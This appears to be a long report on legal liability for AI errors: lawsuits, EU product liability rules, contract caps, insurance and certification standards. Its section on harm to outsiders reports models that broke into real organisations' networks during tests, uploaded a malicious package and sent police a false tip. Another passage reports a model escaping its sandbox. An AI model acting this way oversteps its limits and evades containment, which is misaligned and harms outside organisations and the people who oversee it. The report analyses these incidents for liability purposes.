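In July 2024 the court ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains that the court distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet or an email program because employers had allegedly delegated a recruiter's job to them, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The court also imagined a vendor that secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically black colleges.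 The employers using it would not have intended to discriminate, so the applicants might have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was liable.

In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law to proceed, even for applicants who lived outside the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that the plaintiffs alleged the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California. The court dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

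These were rulings on motions to dismiss. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a defendant making such a motion argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if every allegation is true. The court has therefore accepted that Workday could be liable, but has not found that it discriminated.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let older applicants join a collective action against Workday for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday asked the court to break up the group in a filing on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these applicants. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly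 500 that had not.

That comparison is weak without rejection rates, because most applicants for any job are rejected or get no reply. But the applicants also have a problem, since Workday says the data their expert received did not include anyone's age. The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

The age claim also faces a legal obstacle. Workday argued in January that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reports that the company could cite two federal appeals courts for that position. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That order did not end private lawsuits such as Mobley's.

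The distinction in the 2024 ruling matters most to the bank's suppliers. A model that helps staff draft letters resembles the spreadsheet, while a service that decides by itself which customers get loans resembles Workday's tools. The bank would remain exposed to liability either way. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

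### The EU's new product liability rules

In the European Union, some claimants will not have to prove carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", and the old directive covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this by changing "9" to "8".

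The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Its explanatory recitals include AI systems but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot's wrong answer is information produced by software, so courts will have to decide how to treat it.

The mortgage customer can't use the directive in any case, because it covers only certain losses:

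| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property with at least some private use | Property used only for work, and the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for work, even partly |
| Other material losses that follow from the damage above, such as lost income | Privacy breaches and discrimination by themselves |

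The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, so businesses cannot use it to claim for their own losses. If a coding agent deleted a company's customer database, the company would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

Now suppose that a pharmacy's assistant tells a customer to take twice the correct dose of a medicine, and she ends up in hospital. If the pharmacy offers the assistant under its own name, a court could treat it as the manufacturer. The model's provider could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The customer could claim her whole loss from either, and neither could use a contract term to limit what it owed her. She would proceed roughly as follows:

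1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a copy of the conversation and her hospital records.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. It limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
3. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
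4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because she would have to explain how an AI system works inside, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption if it has the evidence. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a pharmacy that kept no logs would not breach that duty. But the pharmacy might then be unable to prove that its assistant had given the right dose.

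A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals distinguish this from fitness for use, so an assistant could be useless for its job without being defective. A dangerous assistant would still be defective if it carried a notice that "AI can make mistakes". Manufacturers also remain responsible for faulty updates and missing safety updates while they control the software.

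The directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country will be ready. In September, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed Croatia and Lithuania among the countries that had adopted laws, while 12 had drafts and seven were at an early stage. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules start on 9 December. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

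If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. They have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. National laws may also differ on points such as the scope of disclosure, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

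Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. AI systems change so often that the new rules could soon cover many older systems.

The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to accompany its product liability rules and cover claims based on fault, but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, under some conditions, required courts to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Where national law allowed, it could also have covered losses outside the product liability rules.

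American courts are still working out whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product-liability claims against Character.AI could proceed if they concerned the app's design, but not if they concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later settled.

### When a model harms outsiders

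A model can also harm people who have never used it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to conceal what they did.

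Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported another in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In October, Anthropic disclosed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that neither action had much effect, but that Anthropic took months to tell the governments involved. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any known incidents immediately and help affected organisations repair the damage.

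If a model enters an organisation's network, the organisation could sue the developer for negligence. Reasonable care should include checking that a hacking test has no route to the internet, and after the first reported case a developer would find it hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. The developer could not rely on liability limits in its customer contracts, because the victim never agreed to them.

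The victim might still lose its case. If it spent $50,000 on investigators but suffered no physical damage, an American court might treat the expense as a purely financial loss and reject the claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue, but its main provisions require intentional or knowing access. Nobody at the developer meant to enter the network, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a model's pursuit of its target as the developer's intent. The EU's new directive would not help, because organisations cannot claim compensation under it for their own losses.

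The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would address this problem more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In early December it had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its liability rule seems better suited to a break-in than to a wrong answer about a mortgage.

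### The case for and against strict liability

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even without intent or negligence. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable if the tiger hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. He reports that the idea is gaining support as a way to make AI companies take safety seriously.

Supporters of strict liability can point out that outsiders rarely have the evidence to prove what a developer did wrong. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for precautions beyond those a court would expect. In the example above, a bank that checked its fee table every day would still cause $75,000 of losses a month. Customers would bear those losses under a negligence rule if a court considered the daily check sufficient. Under strict liability the bank would pay, so it would have a reason to find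 better precautions or use the assistant less.

Kahn identifies three drawbacks of strict liability. It might not work, because the threat of a huge bill is a limited deterrent to a company that could never pay it. Kahn's newsletter also notes that Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy. Strict liability could hold back open-source AI, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't monitor or recall the copies and could owe money for uses it knew nothing about. It might also push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. For example, a provider that had to pay for a bank's mistakes might prefer to offer banking services itself so that it could control the instructions and permissions.

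Making only the developer strictly liable would also give the bank less reason to be careful, even though the bank controls the fee table and decides what the assistant may do. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for the test break-ins, where the developer controlled the test and the victims could do little to protect themselves, than for ordinary business errors, which the deployer can often prevent more cheaply than the developer can.

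### Would a pass help in court?

The fact that the model passed catastrophic-risk tests would barely help the bank or the provider in the mortgage customer's case. The dispute would be about whether they took reasonable care over statements about the bank's charges, which the tests do not examine. At most, the pass might help the bank show that it chose a reputable supplier.

The bank's own records would be much more useful. The bank could show the court its test on past requests, its monthly samples and what it did about the errors it found. But it could lose the case if the same records showed that managers knew the fee table was out of date and left the assistant running. Passing catastrophic-risk tests would not defeat a disparate-impact claim either, because careful testing for one danger does not justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group.

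Passing a catastrophic-risk test could help the provider if it had tested for the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose criminals got past a model's safeguards and used it to attack a hospital's network, and the hospital sued the provider. The provider could show that it had measured the model's hacking abilities, paid outsiders to attack its safeguards and fixed the weaknesses they found. This would be evidence of care, though not conclusive.

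Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight in American negligence cases, because they help courts decide what is reasonable. But the hospital could use the reasoning of the tugboat case to reply that the whole industry's tests were inadequate. If the provider had also broken its own published framework, the hospital could use the framework to show which precautions the provider had considered necessary.

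Careful testing is a weaker defence under the EU directive, where a manufacturer can be liable without fault. The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A provider could cite months of unsuccessful attacks on its safeguards, but this defence would fail if a method known elsewhere would have revealed the flaw. Some countries may not allow the defence. Complying with mandatory safety rules would avoid one presumption that the product was defective, but it would not prove that the product was safe.

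The documents that support a pass in catastrophic-risk testing can also help a claimant. For instance, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 disclosed that the model had escaped its sandbox. If similar behaviour later harmed someone, the claimant could use the card as evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger. A bank that gave the model wide access to its files after the card was published would have to explain why.

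## What do contracts and insurance cover?

If the bank has to repay the mortgage customer, it will want its model provider or its insurer to share the cost. Providers promise almost nothing about wrong answers in their standard contracts. Insurance may help, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI.

A large bank can negotiate its own terms, while a small firm usually accepts the standard terms online. The terms compared here are Anthropic's current ones, OpenAI's from May 2025 and Google's from spring 2026. OpenAI and Google have since revised theirs, so a buyer should check the latest text.

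### Who answers for a wrong answer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not promise that outputs are accurate, and they leave the business customer to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The business must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. That warning may not protect a bank, because the tribunal in the Air Canada case did not expect the airline's customers to check what they were told.

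OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but not that their answers would be right. Google Cloud disclaims any warranty that its services are free of errors or fit for a particular use.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make the customer responsible for what OpenAI's agent features do on the customer's behalf, including payments. The customer must provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, and raise any payment errors with the financial institution concerned, which in the bank's case could be the bank itself.

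| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google Cloud (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of accuracy | None | None | None |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the family of services concerned |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud, infringement of the other party's intellectual property |
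| Claims the customer must cover | Those related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Those related to its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those arising from its applications, its data or prohibited uses |

*Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in online terms, confirms that OpenAI's January 2026 version keeps the same exceptions to the cap.

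### A $5 million loss

A *liability cap* is the most that one party to a contract must pay the other for losses. Suppose the bank pays its provider $300,000 a year and loses $5 million because of the model. If the cap equals twelve months' fees, the bank can recover at most $300,000 from the provider, leaving a loss of at least $4.7 million.

It may get much less. All three contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, so broadly

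most the bank can recover = the smaller of (direct loss, fees paid in the previous 12 months).

If only $100,000 of the $5 million counted as direct loss, the bank could recover only $100,000. If the failure happened two months after the bank signed up, the cap would be the $50,000 in fees the bank had paid by then. The bank also has to show that the provider did something wrong, which is difficult when the contract never promised correct answers.

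If data leaked because OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality obligations, the bank could also claim for indirect losses under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, but the cap would still apply.

The cap does not protect the bank in the same way, because it does not apply to an *indemnity*, which is a promise to cover another party's specified losses. If the mortgage customer sued OpenAI over the bank's assistant, the bank might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, without limit. The indemnity has no exception for errors by OpenAI's model. Anthropic's indemnity clause is narrower, but it covers claims related to data the customer supplied, which could include an out-of-date fee table.

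### When a cap does not hold

Anthropic and Google apply California law to most of their American customers' contracts. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that the section also rules out limits on damages for wilful injury. The court still allowed companies to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

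California courts also generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. Anthropic's cap has no written exception for gross negligence, so the bank would have to rely on that rule. A model's occasional misreading of a fee table is unlikely to amount to gross negligence by the provider, but knowingly leaving an update running while it corrupted customers' records might.

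The bank would probably have to make these arguments to an arbitrator instead of a judge. Anthropic sends disputes with American customers to arbitration in San Francisco, and those with European customers to Dublin under Irish law.

A cap does not bind outsiders, such as the victims of the break-ins described earlier. But if an agent in the bank's application damaged an outsider's computer systems, the provider might use its indemnity to pass the outsider's claim on to the bank.

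### Copyright is the exception

Providers offer customers far more protection on copyright. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google among the companies that offered this protection for AI outputs before Anthropic did at the end of 2023. Free versions generally did not qualify.

Suppose the bank's marketing team generates an illustration and an artist sues. If the team used a paid Anthropic service and followed the terms, Anthropic would defend the bank and pay the judgment, without a cap. The protection also covers claims about the data Anthropic used in training. It does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the bank's changes to the picture, material the bank supplied, or combining the picture with someone else's content. Anthropic also excludes trademark claims over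 outputs used in trade, so a generated logo is riskier than a generated paragraph.

OpenAI does not cover cases where the customer ignored or switched off a relevant filter or citation feature. Google covers unmodified output, but only from listed services, according to the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. The Google Cloud list names Google's own models, such as Gemini and Imagen. A bank that uses Claude through Google's cloud should therefore check who, if anyone, would defend it.

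Contracts protect customers much less when a product is still in testing. OpenAI gives no indemnity for such products, and its May 2025 terms excluded all liability for them. Google Cloud limits its liability for previews to the lower of $25,000 and the ordinary cap, and tells customers not to use previews for personal data unless it states otherwise. A team that tries a preview feature on real customers' letters could lose most of the contract's protection without the legal department noticing.

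### Suspensions and downtime

Anthropic may suspend its service if providing it becomes illegal or materially more expensive, or if one of its suppliers cuts it off, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Under these terms, a customer could not have claimed compensation for the 19 days without Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a replacement service.

Anthropic can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and Google can do the same for its cloud platform. Thirty days is too short for the bank's six-week retest. By contrast, OpenAI's May 2025 terms normally let OpenAI end the contract early only if the customer broke it or became insolvent.

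Anthropic offers its service "as available" and does not promise uninterrupted use. Google's contract includes service-level agreements for some products. Under such agreements, a provider typically promises a minimum uptime and credits the customer's bill if it falls short. A promise of 99.9% over a 30-day month allows about 43 minutes of downtime. If the assistant were down for a whole day and the provider credited 10% of a $25,000 monthly bill (invented terms), the bank would get $2,500. Its staff would have to handle about 3,300 extra conversations, which would take nearly 280 hours at five minutes each.

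### Why providers limit what they owe

The bank pays $300,000 a year for 1.2 million conversations, or 25 cents each. In the earlier made-up example, the assistant made a $200 error in 0.5% of conversations, an average loss of $1 per conversation. A provider that covered all these losses would have to charge at least $1.25 per conversation, five times as much. Customers who use the model only to summarise meetings would reasonably refuse to pay that.

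The provider also can't see how much depends on each answer, and doesn't control the fee table or the staff who check the output. A faulty update could harm thousands of customers at once, so a company that accepted unlimited liability could go bankrupt and pay none of them in full. In its terms, Anthropic calls the limits "an essential basis of the bargain".

Customers can reply that the provider controls the model, knows most about its faults and decides when to change it. A cap tied to fees also doesn't reflect the possible damage, since a cheap model can approve a large payment. And if the provider pays the same $300,000 whether the bank loses $1 million or $50 million, the provider has little contractual reason to prevent the larger loss.

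How much liability a provider accepts should probably depend on who could have prevented the error. A bank with bargaining power could accept the ordinary liability cap for wrong answers and ask for a higher one for data breaches and faulty updates, which the provider is better placed to prevent. Providers will accept more liability if enough customers want it, as they have for copyright. Google Cloud presented its copyright indemnities as "balanced, practical coverage", meant to give customers the assurance they needed to use generative AI.

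### How ordinary insurance responds

The bank probably already has several insurance policies that could cover part of the remaining $4.7 million. Older policies often don't mention AI at all, so the answer depends on what kind of harm occurred:

| Policy | What it usually covers | AI error it might cover | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some other harms such as defamation | A hardware shop's assistant gives bad wiring advice and a customer's house burns down | Purely financial losses |
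| Professional liability, or errors and omissions | Clients' losses from mistakes in a professional service | The wrong answer about the mortgage | The insurer may argue that a chatbot's reply was not a professional service |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak records | A wrong answer with no breach or attack |

Suppose $3.5 million of the bank's $5 million loss is compensation owed to customers, and the rest is lost business and staff time. The bank's professional policy has a $3 million limit, and the bank must pay the first $250,000 of any claim itself. These figures are all invented. The insurer would pay $3 million. If the bank also recovered the full $300,000 from its provider and kept it, it would still be $1.7 million short. In practice, the insurer might take over the claim against the provider, but the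 same cap would apply.

### Exclusions for generative AI

ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. From January 2026 it offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for this last category. The third applies to separate policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

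The broadest exclusion would leave the hardware shop with no cover for the fire. It would not affect the bank's mortgage claim, because a general liability policy would not normally cover that claim, and ISO's exclusions do not change professional or cyber policies.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to add their own exclusions for AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time, so the requests do not prove that customers lost cover. Berkley's proposed exclusion was much broader than ISO's and applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. A clause like that in the bank's professional policy could eliminate the $3 million payment, even if an employee had used AI only to draft a letter.

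### What specialist policies pay for

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, worked with insurers at Lloyd's of London to launch a policy that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla told the Financial Times that the policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

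A policy of that kind covers only deterioration in the assistant's performance. If the bank's assistant was expected to make costly errors in 0.5% of conversations and did, the bank would still bear the $100,000 a month. An insurer would cover such a predictable cost only for a premium higher than the cost itself. The bank should therefore ask what level of performance the policy treats as normal, who measures it, and whether a single disastrous error counts as deterioration.

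It also needs to check the limit and the exclusions. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and problems the customer already knew about. The second exclusion could matter if the bank's monthly samples revealed a fault that nobody fixed.

### Pricing without loss records

Insurers of AI agents have few past claims to base prices on, whereas car insurers can use data from millions of accidents. Even last year's AI claims may involve models that nobody still uses. AI insurers can instead use tests to estimate how often a system fails, and the cost of similar human errors to estimate how much each failure costs.

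Suppose the bank's assistant will make 10,000 payments a year, and a payment to the wrong account costs $50,000 on average (invented figures). After 3,000 clean test cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which would mean ten failures and $500,000 in losses a year. After 30,000 clean cases, the limit is about 0.01%, which would mean one failure and $50,000 in losses a year. The insurer then has much less reason to charge for uncertainty about the failure rate, even though the assistant is the same.

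The insurer would also want to know which model version the bank tested, how well its staff catch errors, whether the assistant resists planted instructions, and what happens after an update. Some insurers have helped write standards for such checks.

Tests at one bank do not protect an insurer against many customers failing at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will usually be within a few million dollars of that. If the claims all depend on a single fault in a model that every customer uses, the insurer will, on average, pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake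 by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. An insurer can respond by charging more, lowering its coverage limits or restricting how many users of the same model it covers.

Passing catastrophic-risk tests should have little effect on the bank's premium, because every leading model on sale has passed them and the results don't include a failure rate for payments or mortgage advice. Insurers rarely publish their pricing formulas, so outsiders can't confirm this. The prompt-injection results in a system card would be more useful to an insurer, especially for a cyber policy, though the permissions and filters the bank sets could matter more.

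The risk of losing a model over a safety concern is harder to insure. Cyber policies sometimes pay for lost income when a supplier's computers fail, but they typically require a security breach or a technical fault. Anthropic's computers were working when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government order. A bank that wants cover for a similar suspension should ask for it in writing.

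## Which standards address these gaps, and what do they certify?

An insurer may ask the bank for a certificate before it covers the assistant, and the bank may ask its suppliers for one. Several organisations offer standards that could help, but "standard" can mean four different things, and a company can hold a valid certificate for one of them even if its assistant is often wrong.

### Four kinds of standard

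A *management-system standard* sets rules for how an organisation runs its processes. The bank could meet one by putting somebody in charge of the assistant, assessing its risks, keeping records and correcting faults.

A *report on security controls* describes the measures a company uses to protect its systems and data, and what an independent accountant found when checking them.

A *testing method* explains how to measure something, such as which cases to use and how to score them, but it does not set what counts as a good result.

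A *performance standard* sets a minimum that the product itself must reach. For instance, EU rules allow a new petrol pump to be wrong by at most 0.5%.

Checking whether someone has met a standard is called *conformity assessment*. The organisation can do it itself or bring in an outside body, and what the buyer receives depends on the kind of standard:

| Kind of standard | Who usually checks | What the buyer receives |
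|---|---|---|
| Management system | A certification body, which audits the company and returns every year | A short certificate with a stated scope |
| Report on security controls | An independent accounting firm | A long, confidential report with the auditor's opinion and any failures found |
| Testing method | Whoever runs the test | The results, if the company shares them |
| Minimum performance | The manufacturer or a laboratory | A declaration or certificate that the product passed |

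### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit at the bank

The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (no relation to the ISO that writes insurance wording) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO (2023) designed it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Suppose the bank wants a certificate that covers its assistant. The audit would normally go like this:

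1. The bank and the certification body agree on the scope, and the certification body calculates how much time the audit needs.
2. Auditors read the bank's AI policy, its risk assessment and its assessment of how the assistant affects people, to see whether the bank is ready.
3. They interview staff and sample records to find out whether the bank does what its documents describe. They might ask for three months of error checks and the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed them.
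4. The bank corrects any serious failure to meet a requirement.
5. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.

The certificate lists the bank, the standard, the certification body, the dates and the scope (for example, "use of AI in retail customer service"), but it does not give an error rate.

The standard sets no maximum error rate, because the bank sets its own objectives. ISO notes that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so the bank also chooses its own methods. Suppose the bank handles 2,000 refund requests a month and aims to get no more than 5% of them wrong. Staff check 300 decisions and find 21 errors, or 7%. They record the result, trace some of the errors to the fee table, correct the table and report to managers. The next month they check another 300 decisions and find 18 errors, or 6%.

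An auditor could reasonably conclude that this management system works, since the bank set a target, noticed that it had missed it and responded. About 140 customers still got a wrong decision in the first month, and about 120 in the second. If the bank had set its target at 10%, it would have met it. An auditor could object if the bank had ignored the errors, or if its target made no sense given its own risk assessment, but not simply because a 7% error rate is high.

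The certificate also covers the bank's management system, not a particular version of the assistant. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within 153 days, so a bank that adopted each one could run three different models between two annual audits. It would have to plan and control these changes, but it would not need a new certificate each time. If the model's provider holds the certificate, the bank learns even less about the assistant, because the certificate covers the provider's processes and not the bank's fee table.

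The certificate still has some value. A company with no error target and nobody in charge might never have noticed the 7%. A customer of a certified bank also knows that monthly figures should exist, and can ask to see them.

### Rules for the auditors

In July 2025 ISO and IEC published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the organisations that issue these certificates. BSI, the British standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that auditors need specific competence criteria because the certification market is new. The standard adds AI requirements to the general rules for auditing management systems. According to ISO (2025), its subjects include auditors' knowledge, conflicts of interest, audit length, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates.

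ISO also separates management system certification from product certification. A product scheme can use a 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating work, but a company must follow other rules to put a mark of conformity on an AI product. If a vendor's product page says "ISO 42001 certified", the certification therefore applies to the vendor's management system, not the product.

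### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard for information security. Its controls cover areas such as access rights, data deletion, supplier security and readiness for disruption. An auditor can check whether a provider follows its own 30-day deletion rule, but the standard does not set a limit on how long data may be kept.

A SOC 2 report follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and *processing integrity*. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year, so it is more useful to the bank.

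The report can show problems that would not appear on a certificate. If the auditor checked 25 former employees and found that two had kept their passwords for a month after leaving, the report would list this as an exception, and the bank could ask what the provider had done about it.

Processing integrity comes closest to addressing the bank's worry about wrong answers, because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But it is optional, and the auditor compares the processing with the company's own objectives, much as in a 42001 audit. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover agent-specific risks such as prompt injection. The AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so a buyer should check which version the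 auditor used.

The availability category would have been little help in June 2026, because a provider with excellent backups can still switch off a model if a government orders it to.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that suggests actions for 12 risks, including false statements, breaches of privacy and help with weapons.

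Two of the profile's suggestions address problems that other standards mostly leave out. It recommends that companies test their fallbacks for a generative AI system, which may include doing the work by hand, and check vendors' contracts for sudden termination and unusual terms that shift liability. Both would have helped the bank before it lost Fable 5. But Zeltser notes that NIST's framework offers no direct route to certification. A buyer therefore usually has to trust the company's claim that it followed the advice.

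NIST also develops testing methods. Its pilot programme ARIA, described by NIST (2025), includes field testing, in which people use an application in realistic settings. The testers' conversations are then scored on, among other things, whether the output met the user's requirements. This is much closer to the bank's situation than a virology test, but it is a way of measuring and not a pass mark. (NIST AI 800-4, the monitoring report discussed earlier, is a survey of problems and not a standard.)

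NIST's CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agents' security and identity. The planned guidelines are voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

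Work on identity could let another company check that an agent contacting its system belongs to the bank, and what the bank has authorised it to do. But an agent with valid credentials can still refund the wrong amount. NIST also plans security evaluations to help consumers compare products, which might eventually give the bank figures on resistance to attack. At launch, the plans included neither a certificate nor a minimum success rate.

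### European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. The bank's system for deciding who gets a loan would normally count as high-risk, but an assistant that answers questions about fees would not.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards to accompany the Act. They cover risk and quality management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*.

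The standards were late, so the digital omnibus postpones the requirements for uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself. The buyer receives a declaration of conformity, a CE mark and instructions that must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A 42001 certificate doesn't give the buyer an accuracy figure. However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider has to decide what is good enough, and the provider's test data may not resemble the bank's customers.

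ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, and Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), published its version in May. Being a European standard isn't enough to give certified companies a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the Commission must also list the standard. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

### From objectives to measurements

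MLCommons, an industry group with more than 125 members, develops AI benchmarks. In its view, bodies such as ISO set broad objectives, and benchmark organisations turn them into precise measurements. MLCommons argues that AI needs continuous measurement because, unlike a bridge, it can behave differently each time somebody uses it. It also contributes to ISO's 42119 series on AI testing.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have objectives but lets the company set the figures. The bank that aimed for 5% errors, for example, chose that number itself. MLCommons describes reliability objectives as coming from standards like ISO/IEC 42001, which is only loosely true.

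MLCommons's AILuminate benchmarks measure the security and product safety of generative AI. They can show how likely a model is to give a harmful reply, but not whether it states a bank's overdraft fee correctly. MLCommons acknowledges that businesses need more than this. It asks how many nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) an AI system should have before a company trusts it to inspect an oil pipeline, but does not give a figure.

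Each extra nine of reliability is expensive to prove because it takes about ten times as many test cases without a failure. If a standard demanded too many nines, only the largest companies might be able to afford to meet it.

### AIUC-1 and its link to insurance

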